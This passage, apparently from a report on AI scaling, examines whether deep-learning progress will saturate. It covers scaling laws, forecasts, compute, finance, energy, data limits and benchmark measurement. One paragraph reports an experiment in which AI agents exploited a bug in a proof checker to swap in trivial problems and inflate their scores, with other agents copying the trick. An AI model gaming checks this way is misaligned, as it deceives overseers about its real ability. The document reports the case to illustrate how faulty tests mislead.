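Under the formula, the large developer's lead peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, when the large developer is spending about $340 million a run, and to 0.01 after twenty, when each run would cost about $110 trillion, or roughly a year of world output. The lead shrinks because both developers are approaching the same floor of 1.7, and the large developer, which nears it first, has less room left to improve. With the exponent of 0.057 from an older scaling law, the lead peaks only after about ten years.

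The data available in 2025 gave this mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had narrowed considerably. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or even growing.

They explained the narrowing by saying that predicting human text requires a limited number of abilities, and that larger models pick up increasingly rare ones. They were unsure whether this argument held for RL and model-generated data, since both change what a model learns. They also noted that small differences in loss can matter a great deal. For example, very little text contains arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that text well.

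### Why a score capped at 100% has to flatten

The most literal case for a wall is *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, December 2025), which fits an S-shaped curve to MMLU-Pro scores against training compute and finds that scores level off near 95%. Shukla takes 90% as a rough stand-in for AGI and estimates that reaching it requires 10^25 operations. At that point, accuracy is rising by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. The rate falls to about 3 points at 10^26 and below 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that each further tenfold increase adds only one or two points.

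These numbers are not quite consistent. The rate of gain starts at 12 points and falls 3.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, so the total gain would be a little over 9 points. That would take the score from 90% to about 99%, well above the supposed limit.

Shukla also based the curve on only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two data points can't determine an S-curve's ceiling, steepness and midpoint. Shukla supplied part of the missing information with an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who use it to describe how loss falls with model size. For compute, Gundlach and colleagues use 0.155, which is far outside Shukla's margin of error. A tenfold increase in compute leaves 46% of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.34 and 70% with 0.155, so Shukla's curve probably flattens too soon.

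Even a perfect fit would have flattened, because scores on the test cannot exceed 100%. A model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points, however much it improves. If scores never fall as compute increases, the gain from each tenfold increase must eventually shrink towards zero.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers behind the 2025 forecast, built on the same fact in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). They proved that the large developer's lead must eventually disappear on any capped score, and showed that a closely related measure of the same ability may have no cap.

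Suppose a model must get several steps right in a row, with the same chance of error at each step. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. The table starts from a model that gets 80% of single steps right.

| Training compute | Score on single steps | Points gained | Steps in a row that it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | – | 3 |
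| 90 | 90% | 10 | 7 |
| 8,100 | 95% | 5 | 14 |
| 730,000 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 27 |
| 66 million | 98.75% | 1.25 | 55 |

The length of job the model can handle keeps doubling, even though the points gained make it look as if the model has stopped improving. Returns still diminish, because each doubling takes 90 times as much compute as the last. Whether the improvement is worth having depends on the job. An engineer who wants to hand over a month's work will notice every doubling, but one who checks the code every few hours will soon notice little difference between models.

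This has already happened in chess. A program running on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so win rate against humans no longer measures progress, although engines can still get better at beating one another.

The 2026 paper therefore narrows the 2025 forecast. It predicts that small models will catch up on tasks where performance beyond a certain level adds little value, and that large models will keep their lead where people continue to value handling longer tasks or making fewer errors.

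The cap does not prove that ability is still growing, because a model that had stopped improving would also produce a flat line. Some scores also level off well below 100%. Gundlach and colleagues quote a fit for image classifiers in which the error never drops below 9%, so no amount of compute would reach the 5% target from 2020. The fit alone cannot show whether this limit comes from the method or from test pictures that nobody could label correctly.

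### What the sceptics predicted

| Date | Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Thompson and colleagues: on existing trends, deep learning will miss targets such as 5% error on ImageNet | Developers improved efficiency and spent far more; deep learning remained the leading method |
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | GPT-4 came out a year later, and Marcus himself counts it among the obvious leaps |
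| June 2024 | Obsolete: the next generation of language models will be a smaller step than GPT-4 was | The reports about Orion agreed, but reasoning models soon offered another way forward |
| November 2024 | Sutskever: pretraining has plateaued and the field must find something else to scale | Developers scaled RL and reasoning; OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pretraining later picked up again |
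| February 2025 | Marcus: expect a major correction in AI investment, possibly soon | Open; the AI100 panel found investment larger than in earlier booms, and "not yet paying its way" |
| July 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues: large models' lead over small ones will shrink | Open; the researchers now expect this for some abilities only |
| December 2025 | Shukla: large transformers are very unlikely to lead to AGI | Open |
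| 2026 | Hooker: compute is becoming a less reliable source of progress | Open |
| November 2026 | AI100 panel: the next phase will rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning | Open |

Sceptics' predictions of trouble have been more accurate for particular ways of making models than for deep learning as a whole. Sutskever was right that developers needed something else to scale, and they found it within deep learning.

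### Abilities that may be out of reach

Shukla compares language models to a dog that can catch a frisbee beautifully but will never learn general relativity. On this view, models retrieve what people have already worked out, and making them larger will not teach them to think. The comparison is less convincing now that models have proved long-open conjectures, which had no existing proofs to retrieve.

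Claims about missing understanding are hard to test unless somebody names the missing ability in advance. Developers also keep adding other tools. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* notes that leading laboratories now connect their models to programs such as Python interpreters, which follow explicit rules. Marcus can reasonably take this as a sign that deep learning was not enough by itself. Developers can also reasonably ignore the point, because a network's weakness at long division hardly matters to users if the network can write a program that does it.

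The case for a limit is stronger when it concerns how these models learn, because they need enormous amounts of data. A teenager has heard and read well under a billion words, while developers train leading models on trillions. The 2020 simulation suggests that this is because a method that assumes little about the world has to learn almost everything from examples. Stanford HAI found that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining, although better data and later training were helping.

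Models also generalise less well than their scores suggest. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which image recognisers did 45% worse on photographs that showed objects from unusual angles and in unusual poses. Performance dropped by 11% to 14% even on new pictures chosen to resemble the old ones. Those systems are long out of date, but the same problem may explain why current models do worse on real work than on benchmarks.

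*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasters' estimates of the length of task AI models can complete with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasters extrapolate from results published by the evaluation group METR, which measures task length in human working time. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

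In 2025, Marcus noted that developers were all demonstrating reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and he doubted that the approach would work as well in the open-ended world. The proofs that models have found since then do not refute him, because a proof is about as easy to check as any work can be. A better test would be a job such as running a project for a year, where the instructions are vague and nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right.

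## The view that progress lasts only while inputs keep growing

On this view, deep learning will keep working, but progress will slow because steady improvement requires compute, money and electricity to multiply every year, which cannot continue for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues against expecting progress to hit a wall around 2029, since companies with a fixed stock of chips can still do research and train new models. But it says the growth in compute behind recent progress "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

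### Why scaling might need repeated efficiency doublings

Lu's paper of March 2026 turns this view into a formal argument. Scaling laws relate a model's loss to the amount of arithmetic its design implies, which Lu calls logical compute. They leave out what it takes to carry out that arithmetic, so Lu adds a second formula:

P × T = C / ε

P is electrical power, T is time, C is logical compute, and ε is efficiency, measured as logical compute per joule. Reaching the same loss with lower-precision numbers, or with a network that uses only some of its parts at a time, raises ε without changing the scaling law.

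With Lu's exponent of 0.063, halving the reducible loss takes about 60,000 times the compute and, unless efficiency (ε) improves, 60,000 times the energy. Lu concludes that repeated doublings of efficiency are "not optional".

To put this on a calendar, Lu supposes that a developer has the same physical budget every year while efficiency doubles β times a year. The share of the original reducible loss left after t years is then

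X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(−0.063)

The expression in the outer brackets is the total compute so far, as a multiple of the starting amount. If efficiency never improves, the total is 1 + t, and ten years of work remove 14% of the reducible loss. If efficiency doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, ten years remove 25%, and if it doubles every 16 months, they remove 31%.

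The weak step is the assumption of a constant budget. If the budget also doubles γ times a year, β + γ replaces β in the formula. A budget that doubles every 16 months with no gain in efficiency therefore produces the same curve as a constant budget with efficiency doubling every 16 months. Lu concedes that larger clusters and more power can provide part of the gain.

Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers spent more. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts annual growth since 2020 at 5-fold for the compute used to train leading language models and 3.5-fold for training costs. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of that growth in compute, and cheaper computing for the rest.

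Still, budgets can't grow like this indefinitely. If the cost of a $500 million training run grew 3.5-fold every year, it would exceed the world's yearly output in about ten years. Lu's conclusion is right in the long run, but until then developers can pay more instead of becoming more efficient.

Lu's evidence that efficiency is doubling fast enough is rather loose. The 16-month figure is the average time researchers took to halve the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier. Another figure, a 280-fold fall in two years, refers to the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5. Lu admits that the two are not directly comparable, and neither measures computation per joule.

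### How much a slowdown in compute would matter

In the earlier example, compute grew fivefold each year and algorithmic efficiency doubled, so effective compute grew tenfold a year and the reducible loss halved in six years. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If developers stopped raising their budgets while chips kept improving at that rate, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

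If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling, effective compute now triples each year instead of growing tenfold. Under a scaling law, the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of that growth factor, so it falls to log 3 / log 10, or 48% of what it was. The reducible loss shrinks by about 5% a year instead of 11%. The 48% figure is the same for any scaling exponent, though a larger exponent makes progress faster in both cases.

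Efficiency might not keep doubling, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. In its model, the growth rate of efficiency soon becomes proportional to that of compute. In the example, this cuts the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of 2 to about 1.2, and overall progress falls to a quarter of its former pace.

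| Yearly growth in compute | Years to halve the reducible loss if efficiency keeps doubling | Years if efficiency slows in step with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6 | 6 |
| 2.5 times | 9 | 11 |
| 1.5 times | 13 | 24 |

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how training compute affects METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. If they are right, each doubling of training compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor, as long as the training method stays the same. They tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers each used one training method across several sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The researchers estimated many of the time horizons from benchmark scores and don't consider the test decisive.

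They then applied their model to OpenAI's plans, in which spending grows more slowly after about 2028. They projected that AI systems would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the projected delay was seven years.

These delays may be too long. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a takeoff in which AI researchers make progress without more compute. Progress has also sped up recently without a matching increase in compute growth. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout.

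### Compute and the money to buy it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives two projections for the largest training runs. One is that these runs will use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The other, in the summary, is that compute could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data. Fivefold annual growth reaches 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five, so the lower figure allows for a considerable slowdown before the end of the decade.

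Longer training runs may soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Runs for leading models should reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster.

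OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was quadrupling each year while the world's total tripled. If the two companies kept growing that much faster than the total, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total, and the computing power of newly sold chips has multiplied by just 2.5 each year since 2024.

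At that point, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep quadrupling its compute. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce that nine cloud companies will make capital investments of $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

Until recently, the largest American cloud companies could pay for this from their operating cash flow. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this had happened by the second quarter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $9 billion more than its operations brought in during the third quarter and still expects to invest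 much more in 2027 (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期*). Oracle expects its capital spending to fall in fiscal 2029.

These companies are still very profitable, so they can borrow or sell shares. But the growth of AI compute now depends partly on what lenders and investors believe about future revenue.

### Electricity and chips

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

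On current trends, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts each. Bengio and colleagues think American power projects and connections between data centres will probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. Electricity is therefore unlikely to stop the growth of training compute this decade, though it could slow that growth if the largest runs need close to 16 gigawatts. In a survey they cite, experts expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

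The largest data centres may soon grow more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the same pace, the record would reach 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have only 3.7 million by then. Companies could still build a larger site by then, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, or they could spread a training run over several sites.

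For chips, the long-term outlook is better than the present supply. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that chip production could support a training run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, ten times more than the current trend requires. (That estimate concerns how many chips manufacturers can make, which is a different question from how far engineers can improve each chip.)

But new chip factories take three to five years to build, and buyers are already short of capacity. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

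Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new computing capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

### Human-written text

Building factories can't increase the supply of human-written text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and say that some models' training sets are already approaching that size. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that credits Epoch AI, there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and developers will probably exhaust them between 2026 and 2032.

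Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the thirtyfold difference between these estimates would delay running out of text by less than four years.

A fuller version of the scaling law shows what would happen when the text ran out:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the two exponents are equal and developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, each term accounts for half of the reducible loss. If D stops growing, a larger model can still reduce the N term, but the D term stays the same. A shortage of text could therefore create something close to a ceiling, rather than only slowing developers down as a shortage of money would.

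Developers can try to avoid this by using other kinds of data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 10^15 to 10^16 tokens of video are available, at least a hundred times their figure for text, but a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph.

Synthetic data, which models generate, is most useful where a computer can check it. In creative writing or strategic planning, where checking is harder, errors can accumulate as each generation of models learns from the last one's output, a problem known as model collapse. Stanford HAI found that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining, which suggests that the problem remains unsolved.

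Paying people to write training text can barely change the projected dates for running out of text, since a billion dollars buys 50 billion words, less than 1% of even the lower estimate of existing text. The money is better spent on building tasks for the reinforcement learning stage, which let a model keep improving after pretraining has used up the available text. Running out of text therefore matters less than it would have in 2022, even though the projected dates have hardly moved.

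### How the 2022 forecast of a slowdown fared

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) is the CSET forecast that compute growth would soon slow. OpenAI had observed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser extended that trend and calculated what continuing it would cost.

At the end of 2021, a model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million to train. By May 2023 that cost would have passed the $13 billion that physicists spent finding the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would have passed the GDP of the United States. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would have passed US GDP less than a year after that date.

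They made a similar calculation for chips. By the end of 2025, a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even with ten times as many chips as they had estimated, the trend would have lasted only one more year. They concluded that it would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

Training compute did fall behind the trend that Lohn and Musser had said could not last. GPT-3 was already well below the trend line in 2020, and growth since then, at fivefold a year, has been slower than the trend. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. The old trend would have reached that size in the autumn of 2022, nearly three years before xAI released the model.

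They were less accurate in expecting that progress would then rely more on algorithms and specialised applications than on using more compute. Developers kept scaling at the slower rate, which was enough to produce GPT-4 and its successors.

Lohn and Musser also underestimated how well engineers would deal with the obstacles. They thought traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and their example of a very large system had 4,480 chips. Developers now train models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They also noted that a new Nvidia chip offered only 5% more computation per dollar than one from 2017, but computation per dollar has since grown by about 50% a year.

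CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later paper, correctly observed that compute was growing more slowly than in the 2010s. It also suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing, which looks wrong now that companies are competing for chips to run those models.

### Whether revenue can pay for further growth

Critics of the middle view can point out that inputs keep growing faster than forecasters expect. In January 2026, Wall Street analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending that year. By July they expected about $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026). TrendForce has raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%.

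Investors have also lent against revenue that does not yet exist. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion computing programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme.

Most of that debt pays for chips. Investors lend to a company set up for the purpose, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments help repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, covers much of the loss. Investors charge 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which has this protection, and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that lacks it and would be repaid last.

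Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But Broadcom and Google act as guarantors for Anthropic, with Google guaranteeing some of the data-centre rent, and this carries a risk for the whole industry because both companies also earn money from the expansion of compute. If demand for AI fell sharply, they could lose business just when they had to cover Anthropic's payments.

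The reply is therefore strong for the next few years and weaker after that. Suppose the industry spends $1 trillion in 2027 and the leading developers can no longer gain compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. With chips improving by 49% a year, quadrupling compute annually would require spending to grow about 2.7 times a year, reaching nearly $20 trillion in 2030, more than 15% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

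## Which observations could tell saturation from open-ended progress

Deep learning has so far improved quickly while spending on it grew quickly, which is compatible with all three views. Choosing between them requires observations on which their predictions differ, and the shape of the growth curve is a poor candidate.

### Why early growth hides the ceiling

The logistic curve described earlier, with performance y, early growth rate r and ceiling K, is the solution to this equation:

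dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

Dividing both sides of the logistic equation by y gives a proportional growth rate of r(1 − f), where f = y/K is the fraction of the ceiling that the technology has reached. For an exponential, the proportional growth rate stays at r.

A technology at 10% of its ceiling therefore grows only a tenth more slowly than an exponential would. If r is 50% a year, it still grows at 45%, and measurement errors of a few percent are enough to hide the difference. The gap in level is also small at first. An exponential that matches the logistic curve at the start is later 1/(1 − f) times as high, so it is 11% higher when the technology reaches a tenth of its ceiling and twice as high when it reaches half.

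The table shows six invented yearly measurements and two curves fitted to them, an exponential and a logistic with a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Measured | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.43 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.79 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 5.92 | 5.95 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 9.25 | 9.13 |
| 8 | – | 35 | 29 |
| 10 | – | 86 | 50 |
| 15 | – | 796 | 91 |

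Both curves typically miss the measurements by about 3%. The exponential grows 56% a year, and the logistic curve starts a little faster, at 59%, which offsets its slight slowing. A ceiling of 1,000 or a million for the logistic curve would fit about equally well. By year 15, the exponential and logistic forecasts differ almost ninefold.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) ran 500 trials in which they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in its early part. The true ceiling was 1. Their estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. A single trial is far more uncertain than these averages, and a real technology provides only one. They also assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

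Real growth may not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a process that nothing slows until it reaches half its ceiling. Even perfect measurements taken before that point contain no information about where the ceiling is.

Fitted S-curves also tend to err in one direction, often putting the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the same bias and adds that noisier data make it worse.

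Oil forecasts have both failed and succeeded. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production kept rising. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) estimates the final total for American crude oil from traditional wells with a 2.8% margin of error, but the data now cover 85% of that curve, so little is left to forecast.

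### Two curves through the same AI data

METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 of the same models and found that the turning point was on 6 June 2025. The S-curve levels off at a time horizon of only a few hours, twice its value on that date.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the following month. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's estimated time horizon as at least 16 hours. The S-curve fit had put the turning point too early, as such fits usually do.

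The two fits differed partly because they weighted errors differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error by a factor of two counted equally for a model with a one-minute horizon and a model with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives the last few models nearly all the influence on the fit. By that measure, their S-curve fitted about twelve times better than METR's exponential, though they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

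They also made a more durable argument, that overall capability may be the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. They proved that such a product can keep growing more or less exponentially until the last curve flattens. For example, if three technologies each improve 30% a year, together they multiply capability by 2.2 a year. When one levels off, that factor drops to 1.7, and when a second does, to 1.3, unless a new technology has started improving in the meantime. A fairly straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore doesn't prove that any existing method has much room left. It is more useful to know how often new methods arrive and how much each one adds.

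### How scores, units and sudden jumps mislead

A score that cannot exceed 100% has to flatten eventually, as the sceptics' case for a wall illustrated. METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but its supply of long tasks is limited. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the larger set as nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost every task, testers learn little more than that it is beyond the range of the test. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

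*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem gets worse above human level. Nobody knows how to design a finite, practical benchmark that measures general ability in that range. People cannot supply better answers to compare with the models' answers, and they cannot check the models' answers fast enough. Open-ended goals such as scientific discovery have no maximum score, but successes are rare, so measuring progress towards them is slow and noisy. Benchmark scores may therefore level off near human level even if AI keeps improving.

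A faulty test can also make progress look better than it is. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Their scores could have kept rising even if they had not become better at mathematics.

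Even an honest score can support opposite conclusions, depending on the units. Suppose a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of succeeding divided by its chance of failing, double every year:

| Year | Score | Points gained | Odds | Log-odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 89% | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 94% | 5 | 16 | 4 |

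The same progress is slowing when measured in percentage points, exponential in odds and steady in log-odds. None of these is the true rate of progress, and choosing between them depends on what an extra success is worth. If a company must check every answer until the model is right 99% of the time, the early gains save it little work. But the early gains matter most if one success in a hundred attempts is enough to produce a new drug.

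Time horizons have the same difficulty, even though hours sound like a natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, which predicted success on held-out tasks better. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improves at a steady pace would race through the easy stretch and then appear to slow down. (They do not dispute that measured time horizons have grown exponentially.)

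A one-off jump can look like a permanent change of pace. Suppose capability grows 10% a year, and a new training method adds 50% once, spread over two years. Yearly growth is then 10%, 10%, 35%, 35%, 10% and 10%. In the fourth year, progress seems to have more than tripled in speed. Growth then returns to 10%, although capability stays 50% higher than it would have been without the new method. RL training may have been catching up with pretraining, as some suggest, and that would be a jump of this kind. To recognise such a jump before growth slows again, forecasters have to know what caused it and whether it can happen again.

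### What engineers could see before clock speeds stalled

Microprocessors are a useful historical case because two measures of the same chips diverged. In his February 2001 talk *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), Patrick Gelsinger of Intel reported that clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, had risen fiftyfold in a decade. The number of transistors on Intel's leading chips had doubled every 1.96 years since the first one. He predicted that chips in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz.

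Intel passed a billion transistors on a chip before 2010, but clock speeds fell well short of the industry's forecast. In its 2001 roadmap, the chip industry forecast that they would quadruple from 1.7 gigahertz to 6.7 by 2007 (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). By December 2006 they had levelled off near 4 gigahertz because of power limits, according to a talk by an engineer at the chipmaker AMD (Naffziger, 2006, *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*).

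Engineers could not have foreseen this from the graph of clock speeds. If anything, the graph gave them reason to ignore plateaus, because clock speeds had flattened in the mid-1980s and then taken off again when manufacturers switched to CMOS, a different type of circuit. In 1989 Intel extrapolated twenty years of data and predicted a little over 250 megahertz for 2000, which was several times too low.

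A chip's power consumption rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage, and voltages were no longer falling by much. Gelsinger calculated that on existing trends, chips would soon need far too much power to be practical. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reports his warning that such chips would match a nuclear reactor for heat by about 2010 and the sun's surface some five years later. He still forecast clock speeds of 20 to 30 gigahertz.

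The source of the gains was another clue. Borkar, also at Intel, noted that clock speeds had doubled with each generation of chips, while smaller transistors alone should have added only 43%. Part of the extra speed came from designs that did less work in each cycle, and engineers can keep reducing that work only until there is hardly any left to remove.

Chipmakers kept improving performance by putting several processors on one chip, as Gelsinger had suggested in the same talk. This helps only with work that can be split into parts that run at the same time, as most deep learning work can.

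Airliner speeds also stalled for reasons that engineers understood. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster costs more than most passengers will pay. In both cases, observers could learn more by asking what else had to grow with performance, and whether it could, than by studying the performance curve.

### What each view predicts

Few people who hold these views have made numerical predictions. The table lists what each view implies about six things researchers can at least try to measure.

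| Observation | Feedback loops are mostly unused | Deep learning is near its limit | Progress needs growing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss against effective compute | Follows the scaling law, or beats it when researchers find a method with a better exponent | Falls less than the law predicts, or keeps falling while useful abilities stall | Follows the law, but falls more slowly each year once compute growth slows |
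| Gains per researcher | Hold up or rise as AI takes over more of the work | Fall steeply, and hiring more people barely helps | Fall steadily, while total gains last as long as staff and budgets grow |
| Share of progress due to new methods | Large, with new methods arriving regularly | Small within deep learning; large gains need a different approach | Modest, since most methods need more compute to pay off |
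| Transfer to untrained tasks | Broad, so training on mathematics and code helps elsewhere | Narrow, with gains mainly where developers can train and check | Real, but each new field needs its own data and compute |
| Gain from AI-assisted research | Grows faster than research gets harder, even with a fixed stock of chips | Saves time on routine work but yields few important ideas | Useful until researchers run short of compute for experiments |
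| Energy per operation | Keeps falling quickly, partly because AI helps design chips | Levels off, if digital computing is near its limit as well | Falls more slowly than demand for compute grows, so power bills rise |

The loss curve can test the sceptics' prediction against that of the other two camps. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a tenfold increase in effective compute should leave 89% of the reducible loss, while sceptics should expect more to remain. But if researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from the same models whose loss they then plot, the points will fall on the line whether or not the prediction is right. A fair test would first estimate algorithmic efficiency in small experiments, then check the predicted loss on a large model.

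Optimists and people who think progress needs growing inputs both expect the loss curve to continue while compute keeps growing, so the curve gives little evidence about who is right. A slowdown in compute growth would be much more informative. In the earlier example, cutting that growth from 5 times to 1.5 times a year slowed progress to about half its former pace, or a quarter if better algorithms also depend on compute. If the optimists are right, AI-assisted research should make up for much of that slowdown, so they are probably wrong if progress falls to a quarter of its former pace and stays there.

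Transfer to new tasks is the most direct evidence on the claim that deep learning lacks some kind of understanding. Developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders struggle to find tasks that are new to a model. Genewein and colleagues propose a stricter test as a thought experiment, in which a model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton tries to work out general relativity. They think it is very unlikely to succeed. They suggest that rapid gains on benchmarks may reflect mastery of concepts people already have, and that progress beyond those concepts may be slower. A smaller version, with training data that stops just before a known discovery, would be easier to run, though keeping later knowledge out would take great care.

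The most important observation could be whether AI's help with research grows faster than the difficulty of further improvements, but Genewein and colleagues point out that the difference between the two rates is hard to measure at first. If AI makes research 20% faster each year and improvements become 15% harder, an error of five points in each estimate is enough to reverse the forecast. Surveys of how much time AI saves are much less accurate than that.

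Energy per operation is the easiest of the six to interpret, because physicists have calculated a lower bound, the Landauer limit, on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. Engineers can work out how far a chip is from that limit without extrapolating from a curve. Deep learning has no comparable limit that anyone knows how to calculate. The closest equivalent is the unpredictability of text, which limits how low a language model's loss can go, but researchers can only estimate it from the models' own losses.

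## What the laboratories' pretraining loss curves show

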